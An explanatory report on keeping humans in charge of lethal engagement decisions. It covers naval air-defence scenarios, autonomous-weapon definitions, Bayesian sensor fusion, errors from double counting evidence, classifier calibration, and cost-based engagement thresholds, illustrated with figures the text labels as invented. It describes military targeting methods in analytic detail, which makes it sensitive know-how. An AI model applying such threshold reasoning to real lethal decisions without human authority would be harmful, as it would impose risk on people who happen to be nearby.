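# Keeping a human in charge of lethal engagement decisions supported by sensor fusion and live probability updates

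## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a lethal decision?

A human is in the loop of a lethal decision when no weapon fires until a person actively authorises it. The phrase is usually used about weapons whose sensors and computers first detect an object, track it, estimate what it is and sometimes recommend a response. The person then makes the engagement decision, which is whether to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular time. The time and support available for that decision range from several days with a staff to a few seconds with a screen.

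### An aircraft approaches a ship

The Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter 1 Introduction*, an undated teaching text on naval weapons, describes a scenario that covers the whole chain. It is two in the morning on a guided-missile cruiser, about 300 nautical miles off the coast of an unfriendly country. The tactical action officer is on watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat, and controls the weapons while the captain is away.

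A ship's passive receiver picks up a radar transmission from the direction of the coast. The equipment compares the signal with a library of known radars and draws a line on a display, which shows the direction of the source but not its distance. Moments later the ship's long-range search radar registers a faint echo on the same bearing, which gives the crew a position. The crew now has a contact (or track), meaning an object that sensors have detected and are following, whose identity may be unknown.

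Combining the two readings is an example of sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one estimate of what a contact is and what it is doing. The receiver could identify a type of radar but not locate it, and the search radar could only locate an echo. The officer doesn't see most of this process. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes how naval computers correlate repeated detections into a track with an altitude, speed and heading. Ships then exchange tracks so that the group shares one picture, which may hold more than 100 aircraft. The officer sees symbols on that picture and has to select one ("hook" it) to read the details.

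In the teaching scenario, all the evidence suggests an attack. The receiver's library matches the signal to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. As the aircraft nears launch range, its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. Under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how force may be used, the officer concludes that the switch shows hostile intent and authorises the launch of a surface-to-air missile.

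Real contacts are harder to identify. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer captain says that if he saw an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the American carrier, he would first think it was a friendly F-18. Other systems on the ship would soon confirm it. But during the Houthi attacks on shipping, a hostile drone might appear at the same bearing and range, perhaps somewhat lower, and the crew or the radar could then swap the two tracks. Crews therefore trained to select, look, verify and interrogate again, which the captain called hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

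In the earlier example of the approaching aircraft, but without the change of radar mode, the officer can engage it, hold fire and keep watching, or seek more information, for instance by sending a fighter to look. Seeking more information takes time, and at 340 knots the aircraft covers nearly six nautical miles a minute.

### What the computer contributes

Officers in this position rely on a fairly stable set of cues. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher summarised studies of US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years of air defence experience at sea. The studies identified 18 cues, and a participant typically used between six and 13 of them. The six weighted most heavily were where the aircraft came from, its response to electronic identification, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air lane, and its radar emissions.

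The researchers used these findings to build an algorithm that computes a threat rating for each track. They had asked experienced people how much a given reading should change the rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. That is decent agreement, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm or the participants would be right about a real aircraft.

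Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a human expert can accept or reject what the algorithm suggests.

A precomputed decision model goes further than a threat rating because it also assesses what the officer could do about the threat. People build the model before the event, setting out the hypotheses, evidence, options and possible harms, and consult it during the event. For the approaching aircraft, the hypotheses might be an airliner, a friendly fighter and an enemy attack aircraft, and the harms would include those from shooting down the airliner and from letting the enemy aircraft come too close. As readings arrive, the software uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence,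 to update the probability that the contact is hostile. It compares this with an engagement threshold, the probability above which the model recommends engaging. In an invented example, if the probability is 70% and the threshold is 90%, the model recommends waiting or looking again, though the officer may still know something that isn't in the model.

That display involves two human roles. An analyst builds, feeds or checks the model and its data, usually before the engagement. An operator watches the live picture and authorises, refuses or stops an engagement, though in some forces and for some weapons a commander keeps that authority and the operator can only advise. The tactical action officer in the scenario is the operator. The scenario doesn't mention an analyst, but someone had to load the radar library. If the relevant entry had been wrong, the officer would have started the night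 with the wrong aircraft in mind.

How the system presents its estimate matters too. Air defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they trusted a threat rating less when it was a number, because a number implies more precision than the underlying judgement has. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Their complaint is fair, but an operator who sees only "high" cannot tell whether the estimate is just above the threshold or far above it.

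### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Suppose the display now favours engaging, but the officer does nothing, perhaps because they are fully occupied with another track.

A ship's weapon system with a human in the loop fires only if an operator approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless an operator stops it. Both can use the same sensors, model and screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, and therefore in the kind of accident a slow reaction can cause. If the operator reacts too late, the first system may not fire in time to save the ship, and the second may shoot down an airliner.

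A weapon can also select and engage targets with nobody able to intervene. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on a target). Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can operate where jamming cuts the radio link, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

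The official term "autonomous weapon" covers more than machines like the V2U. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A system with a human on the loop meets that definition because the operator can intervene but does not have to, and the department classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Human-in-the-loop control corresponds roughly to what the department calls semi-autonomous, where the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group but a model of aircraft does not, so an officer who has approved "anything of this type" has not selected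 a target.

Government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defined autonomy in a similar way. Their draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the chair's reading, recorded in a second United Nations transcript, a system that picks its own targets within a class set by a person is still autonomous.

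Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a widespread belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop. The policy's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not specify how a human must be involved.

An observer also cannot tell from the hardware whether a human is in the loop. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The drones could operate autonomously, but their design and procedures keep a human in the loop, and a change of procedure might be enough to reverse that.

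A decision-support system is a separate category because it produces information and does not release weapons. A navy can connect the same threat-rating software to a launcher that fires only when a human orders it to, or to one that fires unless a human vetoes it. In the second case, the software becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Software that only advises falls largely outside rules written for weapons. The US directive, for example, does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander. Such an agent might settle most of the decisions in an attack before any weapon is involved.

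### Seconds and days

The warship is an example of air and missile defence, where the operator has minutes at most. Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS Carney during nearly eight months of Houthi attacks, put the whole response to an anti-ship ballistic missile at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and within reach, then make sure no sailor was on deck.

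Nobody can weigh six cues one at a time in nine seconds. Automatically updated probabilities matter most when time is this short, because the software can combine readings faster than a person can read them out. But the targets that leave the least time are not always the hardest to identify. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile out of Yemen is easy to recognise from its origin and speed, whereas "all these drones just act like airplanes". A drone is harder to identify, so the crew has more reason to examine it, and its slower speed gives them more time to do so.

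For a planned strike, staff prepare a list of targets over hours or days, and a commander approves entries on it. A time-sensitive strike, against something that may soon move, compresses the same steps. The most important data here are stored images, intelligence reports, and the records that connect a building or vehicle with an enemy. A live probability is of little use if no sensor is observing the location, and the typical problem is that the data are out of date. Just Security outlines a scenario in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether that selection still covers each tank the drones might now attack individually.

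Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, an American targeting system that uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. With it, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran that began in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders within minutes, when the same work used to take hours or days. Presumably, far fewer people also look at each target file before a commander does, so fewer have a chance to notice if it is out of date.

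### The operator's judgement and the system's picture

Armed forces keep a person in these chains to exercise judgement, so that somebody can notice what the model leaves out and refuse to engage. But the system shapes the conditions under which that person decides. Its software ranks the tracks, which influences which contact gets attention first. Sensor range and processing speed determine how much time is left to decide. The choice between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, made long before the aircraft appeared, determines what happens if the person does nothing. Others may also override a crew's objections. Ziezulewicz's former captain explained that a participant in the data link between ships and aircraft can force an identity onto a track, "regardless of somebody disagreeing with it or not".

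Operators interpret that picture partly through their own expectations. Liebhaber and Feher report that experienced participants began with an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at, and found no evidence that anyone dropped it when the data conflicted with it. Participants fitted the conflicting data to their idea, and in about 36% of such cases offered an explanation for the mismatch. Depending on its quality, a display could correct a mistaken first idea or create one. An operator can therefore fail in either of the two opposite ways that Kahn and colleagues warn of: following the machine when it is wrong (automation bias) or rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

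*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) asks how far a person is responsible for an outcome when all their information comes through a system that has already collected and analysed it. It separates role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to the operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's contribution to what happens. An officer can have full authority to refuse and full legal liability for the result, yet very rarely change the outcome, because every fact that might justify a refusal comes through the system that made the recommendation.

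## How do sensor readings become a probability that a contact is hostile?

Software needs two kinds of estimate to calculate the probability that a contact is hostile. The first is how common hostile contacts are in the area at that time, before considering any sensor readings of this contact. The second is how much more often hostile contacts produce a given reading than harmless ones do. Bayes' rule combines the two and is easiest to follow when written with odds.

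### Updating the odds one reading at a time

In odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the contact is hostile before a reading arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The software calculates the posterior odds by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that reading from a hostile contact divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. When another reading arrives, the software repeats the calculation, using the last posterior odds as the new prior odds.

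In an invented example, 2% of the contacts that approach a ship in some area are hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. The ship sends an aircraft an electronic identification signal, which a friendly or civil aircraft should answer automatically, and gets no reply. If 95% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones fail to reply, the likelihood ratio is 9.5. The aircraft then flies closer and descends (ratio 4), and the ship's receiver picks up a suspicious radar emission (ratio 5).

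| Evidence (invented figures) | Likelihood ratio | Odds of hostile | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| No reply to identification signal | 9.5 | 9.5 to 49 | 16% |
| Closing, descending path | 4 | 38 to 49 | 44% |
| Suspicious radar emission | 5 | 190 to 49 | 79% |

The probability is only 16%, even though 95% of hostile contacts don't reply, because most contacts are harmless and some of those don't reply either. Out of 1,000 contacts, 20 are hostile and 19 of them stay silent, as do 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So only 19 of the 117 silent contacts are hostile.

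The ratios come from estimates of how often each sensor gives a particular output for hostiles and for friends. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) lists these probabilities in a table for each sensor. In the table for electronic identification, whose values Ralston chose arbitrarily, 90% of hostiles and 40% of friends give no reply. That ratio is only 2.25, and using it instead of the 9.5 above would lower the example's final probability from 79% to 48%. Ralston considered accurate performance figures the most critical and probably the most difficult thing to obtain. A sensor's performance changes with range, altitude and viewing angle, and nobody is likely to measure all the combinations, so Ralston suggested a panel of experts as a stopgap.

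Fielded systems work similarly. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, by the Airbus engineer Bodenmüller, describes a NATO standard process that runs in reconnaissance aircraft and in naval and ground-based air defence systems. Each sensor's output selects a row from a table of likelihoods prepared in advance. A second table translates the row into classes that all sensors share, such as "enemy military" or "non-aligned civil". For each class, the software multiplies the likelihoods from all sources and applies a prior called the force mix ratio. It then uses a table of losses to convert the resulting probabilities into a recommended identity, such as "suspect" or "hostile".

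### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the readings are conditionally independent. This means that among hostile contacts, and separately among harmless ones, getting one reading does not change the probability of getting the other. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider name this condition as the basis for multiplying in the NATO process, which they tested in a German air control centre.

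The condition could easily fail in the invented example. Suppose 40% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones close and descend, while 50% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones produce the suspicious emission. If the readings are independent within each group, 20% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones produce both, so the joint ratio is 20. But a storm could make an airliner descend towards the ship and turn up its weather radar, which the receiver might mistake for a military one. If 40% of the harmless aircraft that close and descend also produce the emission, then 4% of harmless contacts produce both readings. The joint ratio is then only 5, and the true probability that the contact is hostile is 49%. The software used a ratio of 5 for the emission, but the correct ratio once the descent was known was 1.25.

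An operator cannot discover this error from a display that shows 79%, because three independent readings with the same ratios would also produce 79%. Listing the readings beside the number wouldn't reveal the error either, because it lies in how often the readings occur together among harmless aircraft, and estimating that takes data on many earlier contacts. An operator who knew about the storm might suspect the problem, but could hardly work out the correction in a few seconds.

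Automatic checks don't reliably catch this error. The process Bodenmüller describes compares sources in pairs and alerts the operator when they conflict, but readings with a shared cause tend to agree. It also compares the combined evidence with the prior. That check might produce an alert here because the evidence points to a class of contact that is rare in the area, but it would do the same for a real attacker.

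Sensor networks can create the same error by sending one measurement along two routes, which tracking engineers call "data incest". Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for a tracking software library, demonstrates it with two simulated sensors following three moving objects. One sensor reports directly to the main fusion node and also to a second node, which merges the data with the other sensor's and sends the result to the main node. The extra route adds no new measurements but shrinks the stated uncertainty about the objects' positions, and the tutorial warns that a naive observer might mistake this for better performance. *Classification of Uncertainty Sources for Reliable Bayesian Estimation* likewise warns that the uncertainty a filter reports can mislead users into thinking its estimate is reliable, because the reported figure is correct only under strict assumptions.

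### Bayesian networks

The usual remedy is to put the shared cause into the model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. For combat identification, an analyst typically makes the contact's identity one variable and draws an arrow from it to each sensor reading. With no other variables, the network does the multiplication in the table above, and engineers call it naive. To account for a storm, the analyst has to think of storms beforehand, add a "storm" variable with arrows to both the flight path and the emission, and fill in how often harmless aircraft descend and emit with and without a storm. With the right figures, the network gives 49%.

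Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, built such networks to distinguish a missile's re-entry vehicle, a roughly conical object that carries the warhead, from a cylindrical missile part flying nearby. The radar measurements, such as apparent length, all depended on the viewing angle, so the researchers added the angle as a variable, divided it into bins, and tabulated the measurements for each shape in each bin. The network had to estimate the angle together with the shape. It outperformed the naive network, and the best configuration, with only four measurements, picked the cone 99.9% of the time. However, the researchers filled the tables and tested the network with the same noise-free simulated data, which they cautioned could make the result too optimistic.

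Maurer and colleagues also report that naive networks often do nearly as well as complex ones with less computation, which is a good argument for simplicity when a missile is on its way. But this finding is mostly about picking the right object, and double counting can inflate every object's score without changing which one ranks first. An engagement threshold depends on the score itself. The contact in the example might be the most suspicious one on the screen at either 79% or 49%, but a commander could reasonably treat the two very differently. NATO's standard addresses double counting, and the 2009 edition, *Identification Data Combining Process*, has a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources.

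### When a person's report becomes evidence

Operators may also supply evidence by looking at a camera image or a flight path and telling the system that the contact looks hostile. The fusion software can treat this report as one more reading. Suppose, in the invented example, that the operator sees 79% on the display, studies the track and reports it as hostile. If the software gives the report a ratio of 3, as though the operator had reached the judgement independently, the displayed probability rises to 92%. The operator may then take the rise as confirmation, although their own report caused it. If they had relied only on the display, the correct ratio was 1 and the probability should not have changed.

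Muesing (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, studies operators as "human sensors" and identifies this double counting as a problem. A person's error rates are hard to measure in advance, particularly when there are many types of target to confuse, and a person who has just called something hostile is more likely to do so again. Muesing's model estimates the operator's error rates during use and lets each report depend on the previous one. It can also work out when a question is worth the operator's time. In simulations, it improved on the machine's own classifications across operators of varying skill. The operators were also simulated, so the results don't establish that real people's reports depend on one another, or on the display, in the way the model assumes.

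Double counting can also happen between ships. Ralston notes that an identification on a command network may come from an earlier visual sighting or electronic interrogation, so a crew that combines it with its own sighting may be counting one observation twice. Bodenmüller adds that ships and aircraft commonly exchange only the final identity over their data links, so the receiving crew cannot assess the evidence behind it. Bodenmüller prefers to exchange the likelihoods from each source, which preserves more information, but the receiving software would still need a record of which original observation each likelihood came from.

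### Wrong priors, wrong tracks and missing data

A prior that is right in one theatre can be badly wrong in another. With the same three readings as in the table, a prior of 10% would have produced 95%, and a prior of 0.2% only 28%. If a crew loads the prior for a hostile coast and then sails into a busy civil air lane, the system will therefore rate far too many contacts as dangerous. Ralston considers an extreme case in which 99% of unknown aircraft are friendly, as might happen several days into a successful air campaign. Even if all four of the hypothetical sensors indicate "hostile", the combined ratio is 270 and the probability reaches only 73%. Under the penalties Ralston assumes for errors, no combination of sensor outputs justifies declaring an aircraft hostile in this case.

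More reassuringly, Stroscher and Schneider found in a feasibility study that imprecise priors and likelihoods caused no problem as long as the sources were known and contributed something to the identification. However, they helped to develop the process, and their paper gives no figures for this result. It is plausible when a contact has several strong readings, because these can outweigh a mistaken prior, but less plausible when there are only one or two weak readings. Stroscher and Schneider also found that live data behaved differently from what the sensors' specifications suggested, and that setting the parameters properly required intensive testing.

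A correct probability can also end up on the wrong object. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes a track that is identified as an adversary and then passes so close to a civilian's track that the system can no longer tell them apart. A crew that doesn't know this happened may apply good evidence to the wrong craft. Farrell's method attaches the ambiguous identity to both tracks until something separates them. If new evidence shows that one is the civilian, the software concludes that the other is the adversary. This inference saves time, but it is risky because it turns evidence about one craft into a reason to fire on another. It fails if the original identification was wrong or a third craft was present.

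Weak sensors make it harder to match tracks. In one of Maurer and colleagues' simulations, two sensors each followed three objects, and software matched the two sets of tracks using only the objects' features. The probability of the correct matching reached 0.9 by the second measurement with strong sensors, but rose only from about 0.17 to 0.5 after twelve measurements with weak ones.

Data can also be late or incomplete. *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms* (Thomas and Turpen, 2013) reports that older sensors on tactical aircraft frequently omit some or all of the information about their uncertainty, and that system delays make it unclear exactly when a reading was taken. Software that needs those values has to assume them. A missing reading also differs from a negative one. If a contact doesn't reply to an identification signal, that is evidence, but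 if the interrogating equipment was broken, there is no evidence and the likelihood ratio should be 1. A system that records the fault as "no reply" would, in the invented example, wrongly multiply the odds by 9.5.

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and type over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions, but Bodenmüller warns that anyone can easily falsify these broadcasts. The Airbus system compares them with stored intelligence and alerts the operator to discrepancies. The operator can then exclude the data or mark the vessel as a spoofing target. As enemies learn to imitate harmless ships, the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule uses for a harmless-looking broadcast moves towards 1, so a system that uses tables compiled before the trick became common will give the broadcast too much weight.

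*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) proposes a way to deal with compromised platforms inside one's own network. Each platform predicts what its neighbours should have seen, given their positions and fields of view, and compares this with what they reported. It then gives more weight to data from neighbours it has come to trust. This presumably helps little when only one platform can see the contact, since there is nothing to compare.

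### Ignorance and even odds

A Bayesian model needs a prior even when nobody has any information. A common choice is to give every hypothesis the same probability. If there are two hypotheses, hostile and not hostile, a contact the crew knows nothing about then has a 50% probability of being hostile. A contact with strong evidence both for and against its being hostile might also get 50%. An operator would probably want to handle the two differently, for instance by pointing another sensor at the unknown contact.

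Evidential methods, which mostly derive from Dempster-Shafer theory, distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. They distribute a total weight of 1 over sets of hypotheses as well as single ones. When nothing is known, all the weight goes on the set "hostile or not hostile" and isn't divided between the two. A hypothesis's belief is the weight committed specifically to it, and its plausibility is all the weight that doesn't rule it out. In a combat identification example in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), "hostile" has a belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.26, while "friend" has a belief of 0.16 and a plausibility of 0.73. The wide gaps between belief and plausibility show how much uncertainty remains after the sensor readings.

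Farrell argues for a variant called the transferable belief model, which can also put weight on the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Farrell uses a well-known puzzle in which one doctor thinks a patient has a migraine (99%) or a stroke (1%), and a second thinks it is allergies (99%) or a stroke (1%). Multiplying the opinions and rescaling them to add up to 100% makes a stroke certain, though both doctors considered it very unlikely. Standard Dempster-Shafer theory gives the same answer. Farrell's preferred model assigns 99.99% to "something else". For a crew facing a type of drone that isn't in its library, that would be more useful than a confident choice among the wrong types.

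A Bayesian can reply that the puzzle depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given it 1%, and lowered their own favoured diagnosis by one percentage point, the same multiplication would give a stroke a probability of about 0.5%. A Bayesian model can also include "something else" as a hypothesis. This reply seems largely right, but it relies on analysts to avoid zeros and remember the extra hypothesis.

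Evidential methods also have drawbacks. In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, Hammond (2017) expected an evidential network to rank threats to a warship more realistically because it can represent ignorance, but found the mathematics significantly more complex. Dependent evidence also remains a problem, and the developers of the naval sonar aid described in *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) had to add a special algorithm to handle it. When Maurer and colleagues compared evidential and Bayesian methods on a simulated missile attack, the results depended on how they converted sensor readings into weights. With one conversion, the evidential method lagged behind the Bayesian network when sensors were weak, but with another the two agreed well. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario suited the Bayesian method perfectly.

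The distinction between ignorance and even odds can also disappear at the last step. To make a decision, Farrell's model converts its weights into ordinary probabilities by dividing the weight on each set equally among its members. Complete ignorance about whether a contact is hostile then becomes 50% again. So if the display shows only the final probability, the operator gains little from the more elaborate method.

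### Do the probabilities match what happens?

A system is calibrated if contacts that it rates 80% hostile prove to be hostile about 80% of the time. Testers can check this without knowing which error caused a mismatch, so it is a useful test of all the steps above. Calibration matters particularly for image classifiers, because their scores look like probabilities even when they are poorly calibrated. In the system Bodenmüller describes, a neural network and a model-based method classify objects seen by cameras, and the software feeds their output directly into the fusion because it already has the form of a probability distribution.

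Treating a classifier's score as a likelihood can cause errors even when the classifier is accurate, because the score usually reflects both the image and the mix of objects in the training data. If 80% of the training images showed hostile vehicles, a score of 80% adds no evidence, but the fusion process would still multiply the odds of hostility by 4.

The scores are often too high. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested several corrections on a neural network that recognises targets in MSTAR, a collection of 3,671 radar images of military vehicles. They trained it on images from one viewing angle, tested it on others, and repeated this with as little as a tenth of the training data. Two established corrections helped little or made matters worse. With the smallest training set, one left an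 average gap between confidence and accuracy of 30 percentage points under one setting and 6 points under another. The most dependable established method was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number chosen to make its confidence fit known results.

In simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), a classifier's confidence became more inflated as one of two classes became rarer, and hostile contacts are usually the rare class. Calibration can correct a classifier's confidence, but the correction may not hold on new data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports that a calibrated classifier for a space launcher was significantly miscalibrated on a second set of test data, and attributes this to a different proportion of failures from the one in the calibration data. Like a prior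 taken from another theatre, a classifier's calibration can be wrong where the proportion of hostile contacts is different.

Newer techniques do better, at least in civil applications. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compares methods that fuse optical and radar images of the ground, and finds that the confidence of several recent ones stays close to their accuracy. The best of them remained stable even where cloud hid the ground from the optical sensor, though an enemy, unlike cloud, might change its behaviour to defeat the software. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) proposes a correction that works on the logarithm of the odds. With two classes, it scales the log-odds and then shifts them. The scaling can undo general overconfidence and the shift can correct for a wrong prior, but both have to be fitted to cases whose true answer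 is known.

It is much harder to find out how well fielded military systems are calibrated. Bodenmüller reports that the Airbus systems' identifications met military operators' expectations, but says publishing real results would disclose restricted information. Meeting expectations is also a weaker test than being correct. Operators need to know how far they can rely on an identification, and Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, found that the measures then available did not fully show this. A navy could in principle record every contact its software rated about 80% likely to be hostile and later establish what each one was, but collecting enough of them might take a long time in waters where 98% of contacts are harmless.

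## What is decided in advance, and what is left to the moment?

Before an event, analysts can settle almost everything about an engagement decision except what the contact is. They can work out which evidence would justify firing. During the event, the crew gathers the evidence and decides whether to follow the model. In the invented example, the evidence put the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 79%, but that number alone isn't enough to decide whether to fire.

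### The parts of a decision network

A decision network, also called an influence diagram, is a Bayesian network with options and outcomes added. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* (Lehner and Sadigh, 2013; first published in 1993 with US Navy funding) describes three kinds of node. A chance node represents something uncertain, such as the contact's identity or its reply to an identification signal, and holds a table of probabilities. A decision node lists the options. A value node assigns a number to every combination of an option and a true state of the world.

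An arrow from a chance node to the decision node means that the crew will know the chance node's outcome when it decides. The sensor readings have such arrows. The contact's identity doesn't, because the crew never observes it directly. It has an arrow to the value node, since the result of firing depends on what the aircraft really was. With two identities (hostile or harmless) and two options (engage or hold fire), the value node needs only four numbers.

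### The engagement threshold

Those four numbers determine the engagement threshold. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (2013), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, first presented in 1989, define the threshold as the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good on average. If *p* is the probability that the contact is hostile, engaging is a mistake with probability 1 − *p* and holding is a mistake with probability *p*. So:

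expected cost of engaging = (1 − *p*) × cost of wrongly engaging

expected cost of holding = *p* × cost of wrongly holding

The two are equal when *p* has the value

*p\** = cost of wrongly engaging / (cost of wrongly engaging + cost of wrongly holding)

Suppose wrongly engaging carries a loss of 9 units and wrongly holding fire a loss of 1. The threshold for engaging is then 9/10, or 90%. For the contact at 79%, the expected loss is about 1.85 units for engaging and 0.79 for holding, so the model's recommendation is to hold fire.

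Each loss is a difference between two outcomes. The loss from wrongly holding fire is how much worse off the ship is than if it had engaged the same hostile aircraft. If a second layer of defence would halve that loss to 0.5, the threshold for engaging rises to about 95%, so a well-protected ship can require stronger evidence before it fires.

The formula contains no sensor readings, so analysts can work out in advance how much evidence the crew will need. With prior odds of 1 to 49 and a threshold of 9 to 1, the combined likelihood ratio has to exceed 441. The three readings in the example had a combined ratio of 190. Heckerman and colleagues also give a version that adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, and a sailor could do that sum from a printed card. The readings then score 2.25, 1.39 and 1.61, for a total of 5.25, while the required total is more than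 6.09.

### Costs are value judgements

The ratio of 9 to 1 expresses a view that destroying one harmless aircraft is as bad as failing to engage nine hostile ones. Nobody can measure this ratio. Ralston describes such weights as "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities" that depend on considerations such as what the attackers are likely to carry, how vulnerable their targets are, how well other defences work, and the military and political consequences of killing friends. The next section, on responsibility, discusses who should set the weights. Whoever does so decides, perhaps weeks ahead, how much risk to impose on people who happen to fly past. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, one in ten of the contacts that a crew engages at exactly 90% will be harmless.

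Ralston's illustration uses five labels instead of two options, and only "hostile" would normally lead straight to an engagement. The costs were arbitrary, but they imply a 90% threshold for the top label, the same as in the example here. Ralston assumed that 90% of unknown aircraft were friendly and that there were four mediocre sensors. The second column below shows Ralston's thresholds converted to probabilities.

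| Label | Probability of hostile | Share of true hostiles | Share of true friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | above 90% | 13% | 0.06% |
| Unknown, assume enemy | 41–90% | 65% | 4% |
| Unknown, evaluated | 17–41% | 6% | 2% |
| Unknown, assume friend | 9–17% | 7% | 5% |
| Friend | below 9% | 9% | 88% |

The rule almost never labels a friend "hostile", but it gives that label to only about one in eight hostile aircraft. Most of the others are labeled "unknown, assume enemy". So a strict threshold still leaves the operator with the hard cases, grouped in a category where the model has not recommended firing but the operator has good reason to worry.

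Rules of engagement often express the same trade-off in words. Ralston's example is a rule to engage only if a visual check or a target-recognition sensor indicates "hostile" and neither electronic identification nor the command network indicates "friend". A rule like this implies a view of how bad it is to engage a friend compared with failing to engage a hostile, even if nobody has stated that view. Ralston's four sensors can produce 54 combinations of readings, which allows about 10^16 different rules for when to fire. Ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio leaves only 55 rules worth considering, from "never engage" to "always engage". For each of these, no other rule engages more hostiles without also engaging more friends. The choice among the 55 depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on the prior probability that the target is hostile.

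A commander who dislikes assigning a numerical value to lives might prefer to cap the error rate, for instance by requiring that the system declare fewer than 1% of friends hostile. Ralston finds that under such caps, mediocre sensors make no declaration much of the time. A low error rate can also still produce many false declarations when few contacts are hostile. In waters where 98% of contacts are harmless, a 1% error rate means about ten false declarations per 1,000 contacts and at most 20 correct ones, so roughly a third or more of the contacts declared hostile would be harmless.

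### A threshold that moves with time

The consequences of each choice may change while the crew is deciding. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) studied this problem in emergency medicine in their 1991 paper *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*. They plot the expected value of treating and of not treating against the probability that the patient has the disease. The two lines cross at the threshold above which treating is the better choice. Delay makes treatment less useful to a sick patient, which lowers the treatment line at the end where disease is certain and moves the threshold to a higher probability.

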